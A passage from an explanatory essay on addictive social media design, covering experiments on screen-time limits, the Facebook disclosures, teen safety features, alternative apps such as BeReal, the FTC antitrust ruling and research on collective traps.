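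The first was a payment, over three weeks, of $2.50 for every hour people cut from their daily use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes less a day for three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three. This suggests habit formation, since using the apps less while being paid led people to use them less afterward.

The second treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override a limit. Over 12 weeks, use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Limits were optional, but 78 percent of people set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, a sign of present bias.

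The phone limits probably worked better than the gambling deposit limits in the Åland Islands trial because they were tighter. The surveys guided people toward limits that matched their own ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

Participants also behaved less like Becker and Murphy's rational addicts than smokers did. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance and correctly predicted that cutting back would have lasting effects. A fully forward-looking person would have started cutting back before the payments began, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants' early reduction was at most modest, about 12 percent of what the model predicts for such a person.

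Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. Their figure rises from 22 minutes to 48 when they include the effect of habit. If limits reduce use today, the apps are less tempting tomorrow, and use keeps falling until it settles at a new level, which takes longer than the experiment lasted. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how people respond to incentives, though most of the alternatives they tried gave larger effects.

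The experiment treated each app as a whole and included web browsers, so the 31 percent estimate doesn't isolate the effect of infinite scroll, autoplay or ranking. Some people would struggle to put down even a plain chronological feed. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common, with volunteers who had responded to ads on Facebook and Instagram. When the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble American adults more closely, the estimate rose.

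### The dispute over "addiction"

Social media companies point out that there is no clinical diagnosis of social media addiction. The *DSM-5*, the main American manual of mental disorders, includes gambling disorder but has no equivalent for social media. Economists use a looser definition of addiction, which combines habit formation with self-control problems. A person can meet it by scrolling 20 minutes longer than she planned every night, without serious damage to her life.

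Surveys of symptoms can also make addiction look more common than it is. In the 2020 experiment, 84 percent of participants often or always had at least one symptom that the researchers classed as moderate, but these symptoms included checking the phone right after waking up, which over 70 percent did. 41 percent reported at least one of the more severe symptoms, such as losing sleep. Having one symptom doesn't mean that a person has a disorder, and far fewer people would qualify under a standard that required several symptoms and serious harm.

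Participants varied widely around the 48-minute average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones. As with gambling, a small group has most of the trouble, and a rule that applied to everyone would restrict many people who are content with their phone use.

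The measured effects on well-being are small. People paid to cut back improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall index, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain came mainly from better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The limits did not significantly improve the overall index. Experiments in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for several weeks found gains of similar size.

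Even the economic loss looks modest. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is less than 30 cents an hour for 48 minutes of unwanted use a day. The total for all American users is $20.3 billion a year, but they put the benefits of a single platform to its American users at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, people use social media more than they would like but are still better off with it.

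None of this rules out serious harm to some users. An average gain of 0.09 could come from a large improvement for a few people and none for the rest, and changes in mood or sleep may take longer than six weeks to show up. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, so the results don't show how the same apps affect a 13-year-old. The experiment also changed one person's use at a time. A participant whose friends had all cut back too would have had less reason to open the apps.

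More time on an app can mean that the product is better or that the habit is harder to break. To distinguish the two, Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether people would choose a feature in advance. They call a feature addictive if users would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes them want to spend more time on the app in the future.

The Netflix study came close to testing autoplay this way. All 76 participants started with autoplay on, but 62 percent disagreed that they liked videos to play automatically. Of the 38 people who switched it off, about half planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience. About a third planned to leave it off, and 13 percent were undecided. Netflix could suit both groups by asking new subscribers which setting they want.

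## The Facebook disclosures and what the platforms changed

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked a large collection of the company's research on its users to the press and Congress. Facebook could study its users whenever it liked, while outside researchers have to recruit volunteers to find out how a feed affects people. If exposure alone can change engagement-maximizing design, it was most likely to do so after this leak.

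### Fifty million hours

Facebook had already promised to change. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, had been campaigning for apps that people would be glad to have used, under the slogan "Time Well Spent." Facebook (2018) borrowed the phrase in its results for 2017. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company had started showing fewer viral videos "to make sure people's time is well spent," and that its changes had cut time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day.

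The reduction came to about two minutes a day for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. WGBH (2018) reported that this was roughly 5 percent of all time on the site, which implies that the average user had been spending a little over 40 minutes a day there.

The drop in time spent on Facebook doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. Daily users rose slightly that quarter, and revenue was 47 percent higher than a year earlier. The shares dropped more than 4 percent on the news but recovered the same evening, according to *Facebook booming even as time spent on it drops* (2018). Chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg said that getting people to engage with more of their friends' posts gave the company more chances to make money.

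### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook cut back on viral videos before the better-known change of January 2018, when Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall.

Facebook also had a less public motive, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Teams studied the decline but "never really figured out why," one data scientist wrote.

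It guessed that people wanted more interaction, and measured this with points:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text
- 30 points for a significant comment, message or reshare

Facebook then adjusted the points for how well the people knew each other. Before that adjustment, four significant comments earned more points than 100 likes. One BuzzFeed post, about things that white people are "guilty of saying," drew 16,000 comments, many criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

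The change helped Facebook's business. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. KEYT describes an internal note from November 2019 that also credited the new measure with quickly helping engagement. Facebook was still designing to maximize engagement, but it had accepted less time on the site in return for more interaction and more frequent visits.

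Facebook's own researchers worried about the new algorithm's side effects. They found that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier to attract comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative because of the algorithm. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

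The researchers claimed only that the formula rewarded angry posts, and the points it assigned make this easy to believe. Parties and publishers, however, had reasons to blame an algorithm for their own choices. BuzzFeed, which complained to Facebook, had lost 13 percent of its traffic. Facebook's spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

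Staff proposed fixes, including removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook made this change for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests suggested it reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed applying it more widely. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but not to launching it if it substantially reduced the interactions the company was measuring. In August 2021, shortly before the documents became public, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts. User complaints had some effect on this decision, since surveys had helped prompt it.

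### One in three teenage girls

The most famous finding was about Instagram, which Facebook owns (the company renamed itself Meta in October 2021). The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted an internal slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

That figure came from far fewer girls than the slide suggests. The survey covered 22,410 users, according to *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary by Fairplay, which campaigns for children's safety online. But only users who reported having a problem in the past 30 days could be asked about Instagram's part in it. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* says that fewer than 150 teenage girls, across six countries, answered the questions on body image.

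"One in three" therefore meant one in three girls who already had body image problems. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) reports that 22 percent of the same girls said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. The sample wasn't random, and even in a random sample of 150, a result of one in three would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points.

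Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, argued that the Journal had misread the slides. On 11 of 12 issues, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. For loneliness, 51 percent said better and 13 percent said worse.

Her correction about who answered the question is fair, but the defense, like the accusation, relies on girls' own judgment of how Instagram affected them. If they can't reliably tell whether it harmed their body image, they can't reliably tell whether it made them less lonely either. In its notes on the slides, the company admits that the research couldn't show cause and effect, and calls the causal wording of one headline "myopic."

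A similar argument arose over suicidal thoughts. The Journal reported that 13 percent of British teenagers with such thoughts, and 6 percent of American ones, traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied that only 16 respondents, about 1 percent of all the teenagers surveyed, had said this. Facebook's percentage isn't comparable with the Journal's, because most of the teenagers surveyed had no suicidal thoughts. But 16 people are too few to support separate percentages for Britain and the United States.

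The earlier finding was based on fewer than 150 girls, but a later survey in the leaked files had a much larger sample. In February 2021, Facebook asked 50,590 people in ten countries about their appearance, and 37 percent of teenage girls said they often or always saw Instagram posts that made them feel worse about it. This doesn't show cause either.

In the 2019 survey, about 30 percent of users who reported "problematic use" said Instagram made it worse. This result attracted less attention, though it was the most relevant to lost time.

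In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen*, Haugen (2021) accused Facebook of repeatedly choosing profit over safety and asked Congress to give outside researchers full access to its data. She also told senators that engagement-based ranking was dangerous without safety systems, and that Facebook had not introduced these systems in most of the world's languages (MIT Technology Review, 2021). She said the ranking could lead children from healthy recipes to anorexic content (Good Morning America). Haugen had worked on political misinformation and counter-espionage, so she based her claims about Instagram's effects on teenagers on the documents, not on her own work.

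### What changed, and for whom

The platforms made or announced several changes between 2021 and 2024:

| Change | Default or option? | For whom? | Effect on time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden like counts, 2021 | Option | Everyone | Unknown |
| Instagram for children, paused in 2021 | Not launched | Under-13s | None |
| Instagram's Take a Break reminders, 2021 | Option at first | Everyone | Probably tiny, since few used it |
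| Instagram's chronological feed, 2022 | Option | Everyone | Unknown |
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt, 2023 | Default | Minors | About 1.5 minutes less a day |
| Instagram Teen Accounts, 2024 | Default | Minors | Unknown |

Pausing the children's app was the clearest concession, but it didn't change a product that anyone was using. The pause also can't be attributed to Haugen's leak alone, since Fairplay had already been campaigning against the app and 44 state attorneys general opposed it.

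Facebook introduced the option to hide like counts in May 2021, months before the leak. It had found in a trial that hiding them reduced negative comparison with other people by about 2 percent. Four years later, users could still hide likes on their own posts only one post at a time.

The chronological feed might have had more effect as a default, given how much it reduced use in the 2020 election experiment. But users had to look for it, as with deposit limits on gambling sites.

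Take a Break had the same problem. Meta had claimed that 90 percent of teenagers who used tools like this kept them turned on, but a company data scientist later testified that only 0.165 to 0.2 percent of teenagers had used it (Android Authority). Both figures can be true. If 20 of 10,000 teenagers turn a reminder on and 18 of them keep it on, the retention rate is 90 percent, but 9,982 teenagers get no reminder. Meta reportedly projected that 99 percent of teenagers would not use an optional break feature, according to Techwalla's *Ofcom Says TikTok YouTube Child Safety Measures Fall Short*.

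### TikTok's minute and a half

TikTok's prompt was on by default, which should have avoided that problem. In March 2023, the company set a 60-minute daily limit for minors, but they could easily bypass it or turn it off, according to Shepparton News' *TikTok aware of risks to teens, court document alleges*.

TikTok had tested the prompt and knew it had little effect. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), citing documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, reported that average use among teenagers fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4 percent. The average was still 47 minutes above the supposed limit. The stricter limits in the 2020 phone experiment cut use by 22 minutes a day, though its participants, unlike TikTok's teenagers, were adults who had volunteered for a study.

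The company judged the tool partly by whether press coverage of it improved public trust in TikTok. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to revisit the design if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10 percent, or about 11 minutes a day (ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*). Techwalla cites an analysis of internal records that puts the limit for new screen-time tools at 5 percent. Either way, TikTok seems to have been more concerned that the prompt would reduce use too much than that it would fail. According to the court filing, the company didn't redesign the prompt after it had only a small effect (Louisville Public Media (2024)).

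Kentucky's lawyers chose which documents to quote, and one manager's message doesn't prove company policy. A small average effect could also hide a larger one on a few heavy users. But a company that wanted teenagers to stop at 60 minutes would surely have tried a second design.

### Independent tests of Teen Accounts

Teen Accounts, which Meta launched in September 2024, are the most ambitious of the changes. Instagram automatically puts users under 18 into private accounts with tighter limits on messages and sensitive content. It reminds them to leave after 60 minutes of use each day and mutes their notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

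In an Ipsos (2025) survey of 2,005 American parents of teenagers, 93 percent called the time reminders and muted notifications helpful. The survey didn't test whether the tools worked or reduced use.

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports such a test. Arturo Béjar, a former senior engineer at Meta who had testified against the company in Congress, worked with researchers at New York University and Northeastern University. They set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and ill-intentioned strangers, and tried 47 of the safety features on Meta's list. They judged 30 ineffective or no longer available. Another nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight worked as advertised.

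Seven of Meta's announcements dealt with time, and five of those got the lowest rating:

- Teenagers could snooze the 60-minute reminder for the rest of the day.
- Teenagers couldn't set a time limit for themselves. Only a supervising parent could.
- The testers used Instagram late at night for more than ten minutes and never got the promised nudge to close it.
- Someone who wanted notifications only when a friend sent a message had to go through 50 switches on ten screens.
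- Take a Break had apparently disappeared. (Android Authority describes it as on by default for teenagers, perhaps because the 60-minute reminder took its place.)

Sleep mode did generally keep the phone quiet at night.

Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative," according to Value The Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, and said it misstated how the tools worked. Fairplay and its partners are campaigners, and two of the groups were founded by bereaved parents. The total of 30 is hard to interpret because it counts a tool that Meta has withdrawn the same as one that is switched on but fails. Since the accounts were fictitious, the test can't show how much time real teenagers spend on Instagram. Meta could answer that question with its own data, which Fairplay has called on it to publish.

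A wider audit in 2026 got similar results. Researchers tested 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and found that 51 were broken, buried or missing (NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*). On Instagram, 20 of 29 failed, according to Northeastern University. A feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically find it, so some of the features that failed may work for users who search for them. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* reported that the companies largely disputed the findings.

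Research from LSE found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had shifted from protective default settings toward tools such as parental controls, reversing an earlier trend. Parental controls help only if a parent finds them, sets them up and keeps them on when the child objects.

Backlash and the fear of legislation explain the timing of these changes better than lost users do, since none of the changes followed a visible loss of users. Meta announced Teen Accounts just before a House committee took up the Kids Online Safety Act, which Meta had lobbied against. Cayce Savage, another Meta whistleblower, told senators in September 2025 that the company attended to child safety only when regulators were scrutinizing it.

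### What users and advertisers did

There is little sign that Facebook lost revenue because of its ranking. The company took in $40.7 billion in 2017 and $86 billion in 2020, although many users said the 2018 change had made their feeds worse. By 2021 the News Feed had nearly three billion users.

Advertisers are Facebook's paying customers, and in July 2020 many well-known companies stopped advertising there for at least a month. They were protesting hate speech and misinformation, not the time people spent scrolling. The boycott put little pressure on Facebook's revenue, which was $86 billion that year, because the company also sold ads to millions of small businesses that had few equally good ways to find customers.

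It is hard to find any drop in Meta's share price or revenue that is clearly due to the disclosures. Its shares fell steeply in February 2022, a few months after Haugen's testimony, when the company reported a slight drop in Facebook's daily users and forecast weak revenue. But Apple had started requiring apps to ask iPhone owners for permission to track them, which made Meta's ads less effective, and TikTok was competing for young users. Meta's annual revenue fell slightly in 2022 and then started growing again.

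In a leaked study from March 2021, Instagram's researchers found that teenagers were still joining and staying, but estimated that they spent two to three times as long on TikTok. Instagram was investing heavily in Reels, its own short videos similar to TikTok's, to win back their attention. Teenagers were also losing interest in Facebook, partly because they found it outdated and its content negative. This suggests that some users did move to a rival, partly because of negative content, but that the rival was at least as good at holding their attention.

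### Failure or slow success

The disclosures arguably failed if the goal was to change the main product. Five years on, Instagram and Facebook still rank posts by default, and the tools for limiting time are weak or little used. More disclosures have followed, including a 2025 Reuters report on internal Meta research that surveyed more than 1,000 teenagers and sampled what they saw on Instagram over three months (PhoneArena's *Particular Instagram users might be at risk because of personalized experiences*). Those who often felt bad about their bodies saw more content related to eating disorders.

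This research was better evidence than the 2019 slides because it compared teenagers' answers with their feeds. It still can't show whether the feed made them unhappy or whether unhappy teenagers lingered on such posts and so got more of them. Meta said it used this kind of research to make its products safer, and that it had halved the age-restricted content it showed to minors since July 2025, according to TipRanks.

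Meta would also dispute that there was a failure to correct. It points out that the share of American adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8 percent in 2021 to 15.4 percent in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. This counts against the view that social media causes most teenage depression. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and a national average is weak evidence about the teenagers who have the most trouble with these apps.

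The argument that the disclosures worked, but slowly, depends on the courts. In November 2021, state attorneys general opened an investigation into whether Meta had knowingly failed to deal with Instagram's harm to young people. A lawyer can learn from a leaked slide which team did a study, when it reported and who saw the results, and then demand the related documents. The slides' scientific weaknesses matter less in a case about what the company knew. Data from fewer than 150 girls can't establish how many teenagers Instagram harms, but a slide headed "We make body image issues worse" can help show that Meta's staff had raised the problem.

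Later lawsuits have brought out more documents. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, published internal material on Instagram filters that imitated cosmetic surgery. By its account, employees warned about the filters in late 2019, and Meta first prioritized safety but later reversed its position for the sake of growth. The group selects documents that hurt Meta, but a court can also hear the company's side, which readers of a leak usually can't.

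It is uncertain how much of this is due to Haugen. State attorneys general were already opposing Instagram's plans for children before her documents appeared. The figures on TikTok's prompt came out of years of state investigations, without a comparable leak. Investigators might therefore have obtained much of the Facebook material without her, though probably later.

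## Social apps built for less use, and how they fared

People who thought Facebook or Instagram took up too much of their time could have switched to an app designed to be used less. If enough of them had switched, the big platforms would have had a commercial reason to change. A few companies have offered such apps, and the best known is BeReal.

### One photo a day

BeReal, a French app launched in 2020, sends users one notification a day, at an unpredictable time. They then have two minutes to photograph whatever they are doing, with the front and back cameras at once, and can't edit the picture or add a filter. The company wanted to offer an alternative to addictive social networks, according to Superinteressante's *BeReal*. The app had no likes or followers, and photos disappeared after 24 hours (PocketGamer.biz's *Voodoo snaps up photo-sharing app BeReal in €500m deal* (2024)).

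BeReal's feed runs out because friends post so little. Patricia Ramírez, who manages the app in Spain, said in El Español's *Patricia Ramírez (BeReal): "Somos una red social diferente, no tenemos algoritmos"* (2026) that users who finish the feed feel they have ticked something off and can go and enjoy their day. But the design does put some pressure on users to post, because anyone who skips the daily photo can't see what their friends posted.

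BeReal spread through American universities, where it paid student ambassadors about $7 for each new user. In 2022 it topped Apple's App Store and passed 15 million active users. By that October people had installed it 53 million times, but few of them used it every day, according to Cruz (2022), in *Tá crescendo?*

Estimates of how far BeReal's use then fell differ. PrimeTel's *BeReal is acquired by Voodoo for €500 million* (2024) cites an analysis in which users dropped from 15 million in October 2022 to 6 million in March 2023. It calls these monthly users, but they may be daily users, because the measurement firm Similarweb found a much smaller decline from a higher starting point. Its count of Android users fell from 19.5 million in December 2022 to 16 million the following August, according to Europa Press' *BeReal anuncia su relanzamiento en España*. BeReal replied that it had more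 than 25 million active users worldwide.

BeReal claimed more than 40 million users in June 2024 and still claimed 40 million in January 2026. Yousef (2024), in *MMM*, reported outside data showing that user growth and engagement were declining at the time of the 2024 figure, although BeReal's users were more loyal than those of Snapchat, Reddit or Pinterest. The app seems to have lost many of the people who tried it in 2022, kept a loyal group, and then stopped growing.

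Voodoo, a mobile game publisher, bought BeReal that month for €500 million (about $537 million). PocketGamer.biz reported that only a third was due up front. Superinteressante had put the company's worth at $630 million in 2022. BeReal had no revenue and was losing roughly $3 million a month, according to Sacra's *Voodoo Monetizes BeReal for Gen Z*.

To hold on to users, BeReal had already added features such as private groups. Voodoo added advertising, which reached the United States in April 2025 and included ads that take over the whole feed. Revenue rose from nothing to €30 million in 2025 (AFJV's *Voodoo enregistre +16 % de croissance en 2025 et accélère sa diversification*). BeReal kept its daily routine, and Ramírez still describes it as an app without infinite scroll that doesn't compete for screen time.

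### Alternatives that promised something else

BeReal is the fairest test of a less absorbing app, because most of the other well-known alternatives were selling something different.

- **Path**, launched in 2010, came closest. It limited each user to 50 friends, which kept the feed small, but it later relaxed the limit and closed in 2018.
- **Ello** promised in 2014 not to show ads or sell users' data. It turned into a site for artists and closed in 2023.
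- **Vero** offered a chronological feed without ads. It shot up the download charts in early 2018, but never became a serious rival to Instagram.
- **Mastodon**, a nonprofit network of independently run servers, grew from about 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and then lost many of them.
- **Bluesky** lets people choose or build their own feeds. It passed 20 million accounts in November 2024, as users left Musk's renamed X.

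The people behind Ello, Vero, Mastodon and Bluesky objected to advertising, data collection, hidden ranking or a particular owner. None of these apps was designed mainly to shorten visits, and people can scroll Bluesky for as long as they used to scroll X. Their success or failure is therefore weak evidence about demand for an app that takes less time.

A newer app, Locket, may be a better sign. People use it to send photos to close friends, and it has no public feed or infinite scroll. Locket (2026) reported that daily users had grown by 22 percent since January and that the average teenager had just 14 friends on the app. It didn't say how many users it had, so the growth could be from a small base. The company also reported that people were sending 18 percent more pictures a week and that about half of its monthly users opened the app on a typical day. Visits may be short, but the company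 is clearly trying to make them a habit.

### Why a less absorbing app starts behind

A new social app has to overcome network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. The first person in a class to join BeReal, for example, sees an empty feed. BeReal sensibly paid ambassadors to recruit whole campuses, but each group of friends also had to keep posting. If half a group stopped posting, the rest had half as much to look at.

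BeReal gave people little reason to form a habit. Once a user had posted and seen her friends' photos, she gained nothing by opening the app again an hour later, whereas on Instagram she might find new likes, a message or a better video. Having so little new to see kept users from losing an evening to BeReal, but it also made the app easy to forget.

Less time on an app also means less advertising. A witness in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, explains that Meta shows a certain number of ads per hour.

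BeReal's €30 million came to about 75 cents for each of its 40 million users. Meta earned $161 billion from ads in 2024, or roughly $50 for each of Facebook's three billion users. The gap reflects Meta's many years of learning to target ads and its income from Instagram, as well as the time people spend on its apps. But an app that people use for a few minutes a day would need far more valuable ads to catch up.

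Subscriptions don't look like an easy way to fund apps built for less use. When Meta offered Europeans ad-free versions of its apps for €5.99 a month on the web, fewer than one user in 10,000 subscribed. The feed was as absorbing as before, so the offer didn't test whether people would pay for an app designed to be used less. But the low uptake suggests that people who are used to free social media rarely pay for a better version.

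Larger companies can also copy whatever works. TikTok introduced a feature with the same daily prompt in 2022, and Instagram tested something similar. Their users could now share an unedited photo with friends without installing another app. TikTok kept its endless feed, and the idea it took from an app designed for short visits gave people another reason to open TikTok.

### The rival that did take users' time

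TikTok shows that a newcomer can succeed despite these odds. It arrived in the United States in 2018, and by early 2025 more than 170 million Americans were using it each month. It avoided the empty-feed problem because its algorithm picks videos by strangers, which can entertain someone who knows nobody else on the app.

According to internal Meta estimates that came out in the FTC case, young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread. Meta also estimated in 2021 that people who had downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17 to 26 percent less because of it.

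Meta responded much as a company should, according to the textbook, when customers leave. It added Reels, its own feed of short videos, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. TikTok told Australian regulators that Reels and TikTok were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable." Reels cost Meta about $4 billion in 2024. Meta also gave up revenue because Reels initially carried fewer ads than the rest of Instagram and Facebook.

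This was a market correction, but it made the product more absorbing. When Meta withheld Reels from a control group on Instagram, the users who had it spent almost 50 percent more time on the app. Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, testified that he could think of nothing else that had come close to that increase. Meta responded faster and changed more under the threat of losing users than it did after the 2021 disclosures, because the users were leaving for something they found harder to put down.

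### What the court concluded

In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's antitrust case. Whether Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial depended on whether TikTok and YouTube counted as competitors. The FTC said that TikTok and YouTube were for entertainment, while Facebook and Instagram were for keeping up with friends. Boasberg found that this distinction no longer held. Friends' posts now account for only 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spend on Instagram.

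He put the most weight on an experiment by John List, an economist testifying for Meta. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. The paid participants cut their use of the app by about two-thirds. Apart from web browsers, the apps that gained the most time were YouTube, TikTok and whichever of the two Meta apps the person wasn't being paid to use less.

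Events outside the laboratory gave similar results. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook and about 150 percent more on Instagram. In a weighted group of similar countries without a ban, Facebook use hadn't changed and Instagram use had grown by about 25 percent. When TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025, Instagram use rose by 58 to 72 percent, depending on the measure.

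Meta had around 30 percent of the time people spent in the market when TikTok and YouTube were included, far too little for a monopoly. The FTC has appealed, arguing that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued in 2020, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, and more than two dozen state attorneys general support the agency.

The ruling is strong evidence that social media companies compete hard, but weaker evidence that users are better off as a result, because the court mostly judged what people wanted by what they did. Users said in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends, but they spent no more time on Facebook when it showed them 20 percent more of these posts. Boasberg concluded that users really seemed to want Reels. He also found it impossible to believe that they would prefer the Facebook and Instagram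 of ten years ago.

That argument relies on revealed preference, but people may use an app out of habit or poor self-control even when they would prefer not to. Social products raise a further problem, because a person may use Instagram only to keep up with her friends and still wish nobody used it.

### Five friends in a trap

Here is an invented example. Five friends are each deciding whether to join an app. Joining is worth $3 a month to the person who joins. But each friend on the app costs every other friend $2 a month, because he is worse company and makes his plans online. Compared with a world without the app, each person's position is:

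| Friends already on the app | If she joins | If she stays off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$3 | $0 |
| 1 | +$1 | −$2 |
| 2 | −$1 | −$4 |
| 3 | −$3 | −$6 |
| 4 | −$5 | −$8 |

She does better by joining in every row, so all five join and each ends up $5 worse off than if the app had never existed. She would want at least $3 to leave by herself, which makes the app look valuable, but she would pay up to $5 for everyone to leave.

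A gentler rival app can't easily help them. Suppose it would be worth $4 to each of them if all five used it instead, but nothing to someone using it alone. If they all switched together, each would go from −$5 to $4, a gain of $9. But the first to switch would fall from −$5 to −$8.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much users would need if the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much users would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants at their university deactivate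 together.

The averages appear in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for policymakers. A positive figure is what students would need to be paid, and a negative one is what they would pay:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | $55 | $47 |
| User leaves, and others are asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaves (users' answers) | −$24 | −$6 |
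| Everyone leaves (nonusers included) | −$43 | −$9 |

About 90 percent of users put a positive value on keeping their own account when others kept theirs. But 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave. Among nonusers, 83 percent would have paid to remove TikTok and 56 percent to remove Instagram. Users who wanted a platform gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, a reason given by 76 percent for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok.

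Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company in this position can gain users by making life worse for people who stay away. They cite TikTok hiding comments and X hiding full threads from people without accounts. BeReal does a mild version of the same thing by letting only users who post see other people's posts, even though the app takes so little time to use.

### How far to trust the prices

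Students may say they wish TikTok didn't exist because it sounds thoughtful, so the researchers attached money to their answers. Suppose a student says she would leave TikTok for $40. If a random draw later produces an offer of $50, she gets $50 and deactivates her account, but if it produces $30, she keeps her account. Overstating her price could only lose her an offer she would have liked, so she does best by giving her true price.

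Such a scheme works only if people understand it. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this and found that almost all participants did. They also asked about Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5 percent of students wanted to live in a world without it, so the students weren't condemning every app they were asked about. But Maps doesn't have TikTok's bad reputation, so this comparison can't rule out that some students gave the answer they thought was respectable.

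Four weeks is also a short time, and a student might pay $24 for everyone to take a month off during exams but still want TikTok back afterward. So the researchers also asked students directly whether they would prefer a world without each platform. Among all participants, 57 percent said yes for TikTok and 58 percent for Instagram, and individuals' answers closely tracked the prices they had named.

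The two measures point to different apps as the worse one, though. Only 33 percent of TikTok's users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60 percent would have paid for a shared break. For Instagram, the figures were 57 and 46 percent. Both measures still support the idea that many students are trapped. The Instagram price of $6 is also small enough that a modest error in how students valued an unfamiliar offer could matter.

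Students might have valued a world in which nobody used TikTok more than the study suggests, because a campus-wide break removed only part of the fear of missing out. Their friends at other universities and at home would have stayed on the apps. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that college students aren't typical users and that older adults may feel less pressure. Some of the researchers also have a stake in the idea, having founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to spend time away from social media together.

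### Trapped, or just bored?

A simpler explanation for BeReal's decline is that people liked it less. Photos of a friend's laptop lose their charm after several weeks. BeReal had recruited students in groups, so many users presumably had friends there from the start, yet few people opened the app every day even at its peak. This counts against network effects as the whole explanation, as does the Reels experiment, in which Instagram users who got Reels kept all their friends and still spent far more time on strangers' videos.

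BeReal was not a test of whether people would leave Instagram and TikTok if others left too. Most of its users could keep using those apps while they tried it, and so could their friends. Someone who stopped opening BeReal after a month may have preferred Instagram, or she may have had time for only one app and chosen the one where she had more to miss.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people give up their usual apps for a month and use a less absorbing one, some alone and others with their whole group of friends. If the trap is the main obstacle, the people who moved with friends should be much more likely to stay when the month ends. If people find the app dull, both groups should return to their usual apps at about the same rate. Asking each group to vote on a second month would also help, because people could then choose the less absorbing app without being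 the only one on it.

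## Lawsuits and regulators against addictive feed design

Friends who would all be happier without an app can't easily leave it together, but a court or a regulator can change the app for all of them. In 2026, American juries and state governments and the European Commission acted against the design of social media feeds. So far, most of what they have won is for teenagers.

### How to sue over a feed

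In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, makes it hard to hold social media companies liable for what their users post. Suppose a 13-year-old sees hundreds of posts about extreme diets on Instagram and stops eating. If her parents sue the company for showing her those posts, it can invoke Section 230 as a defense.

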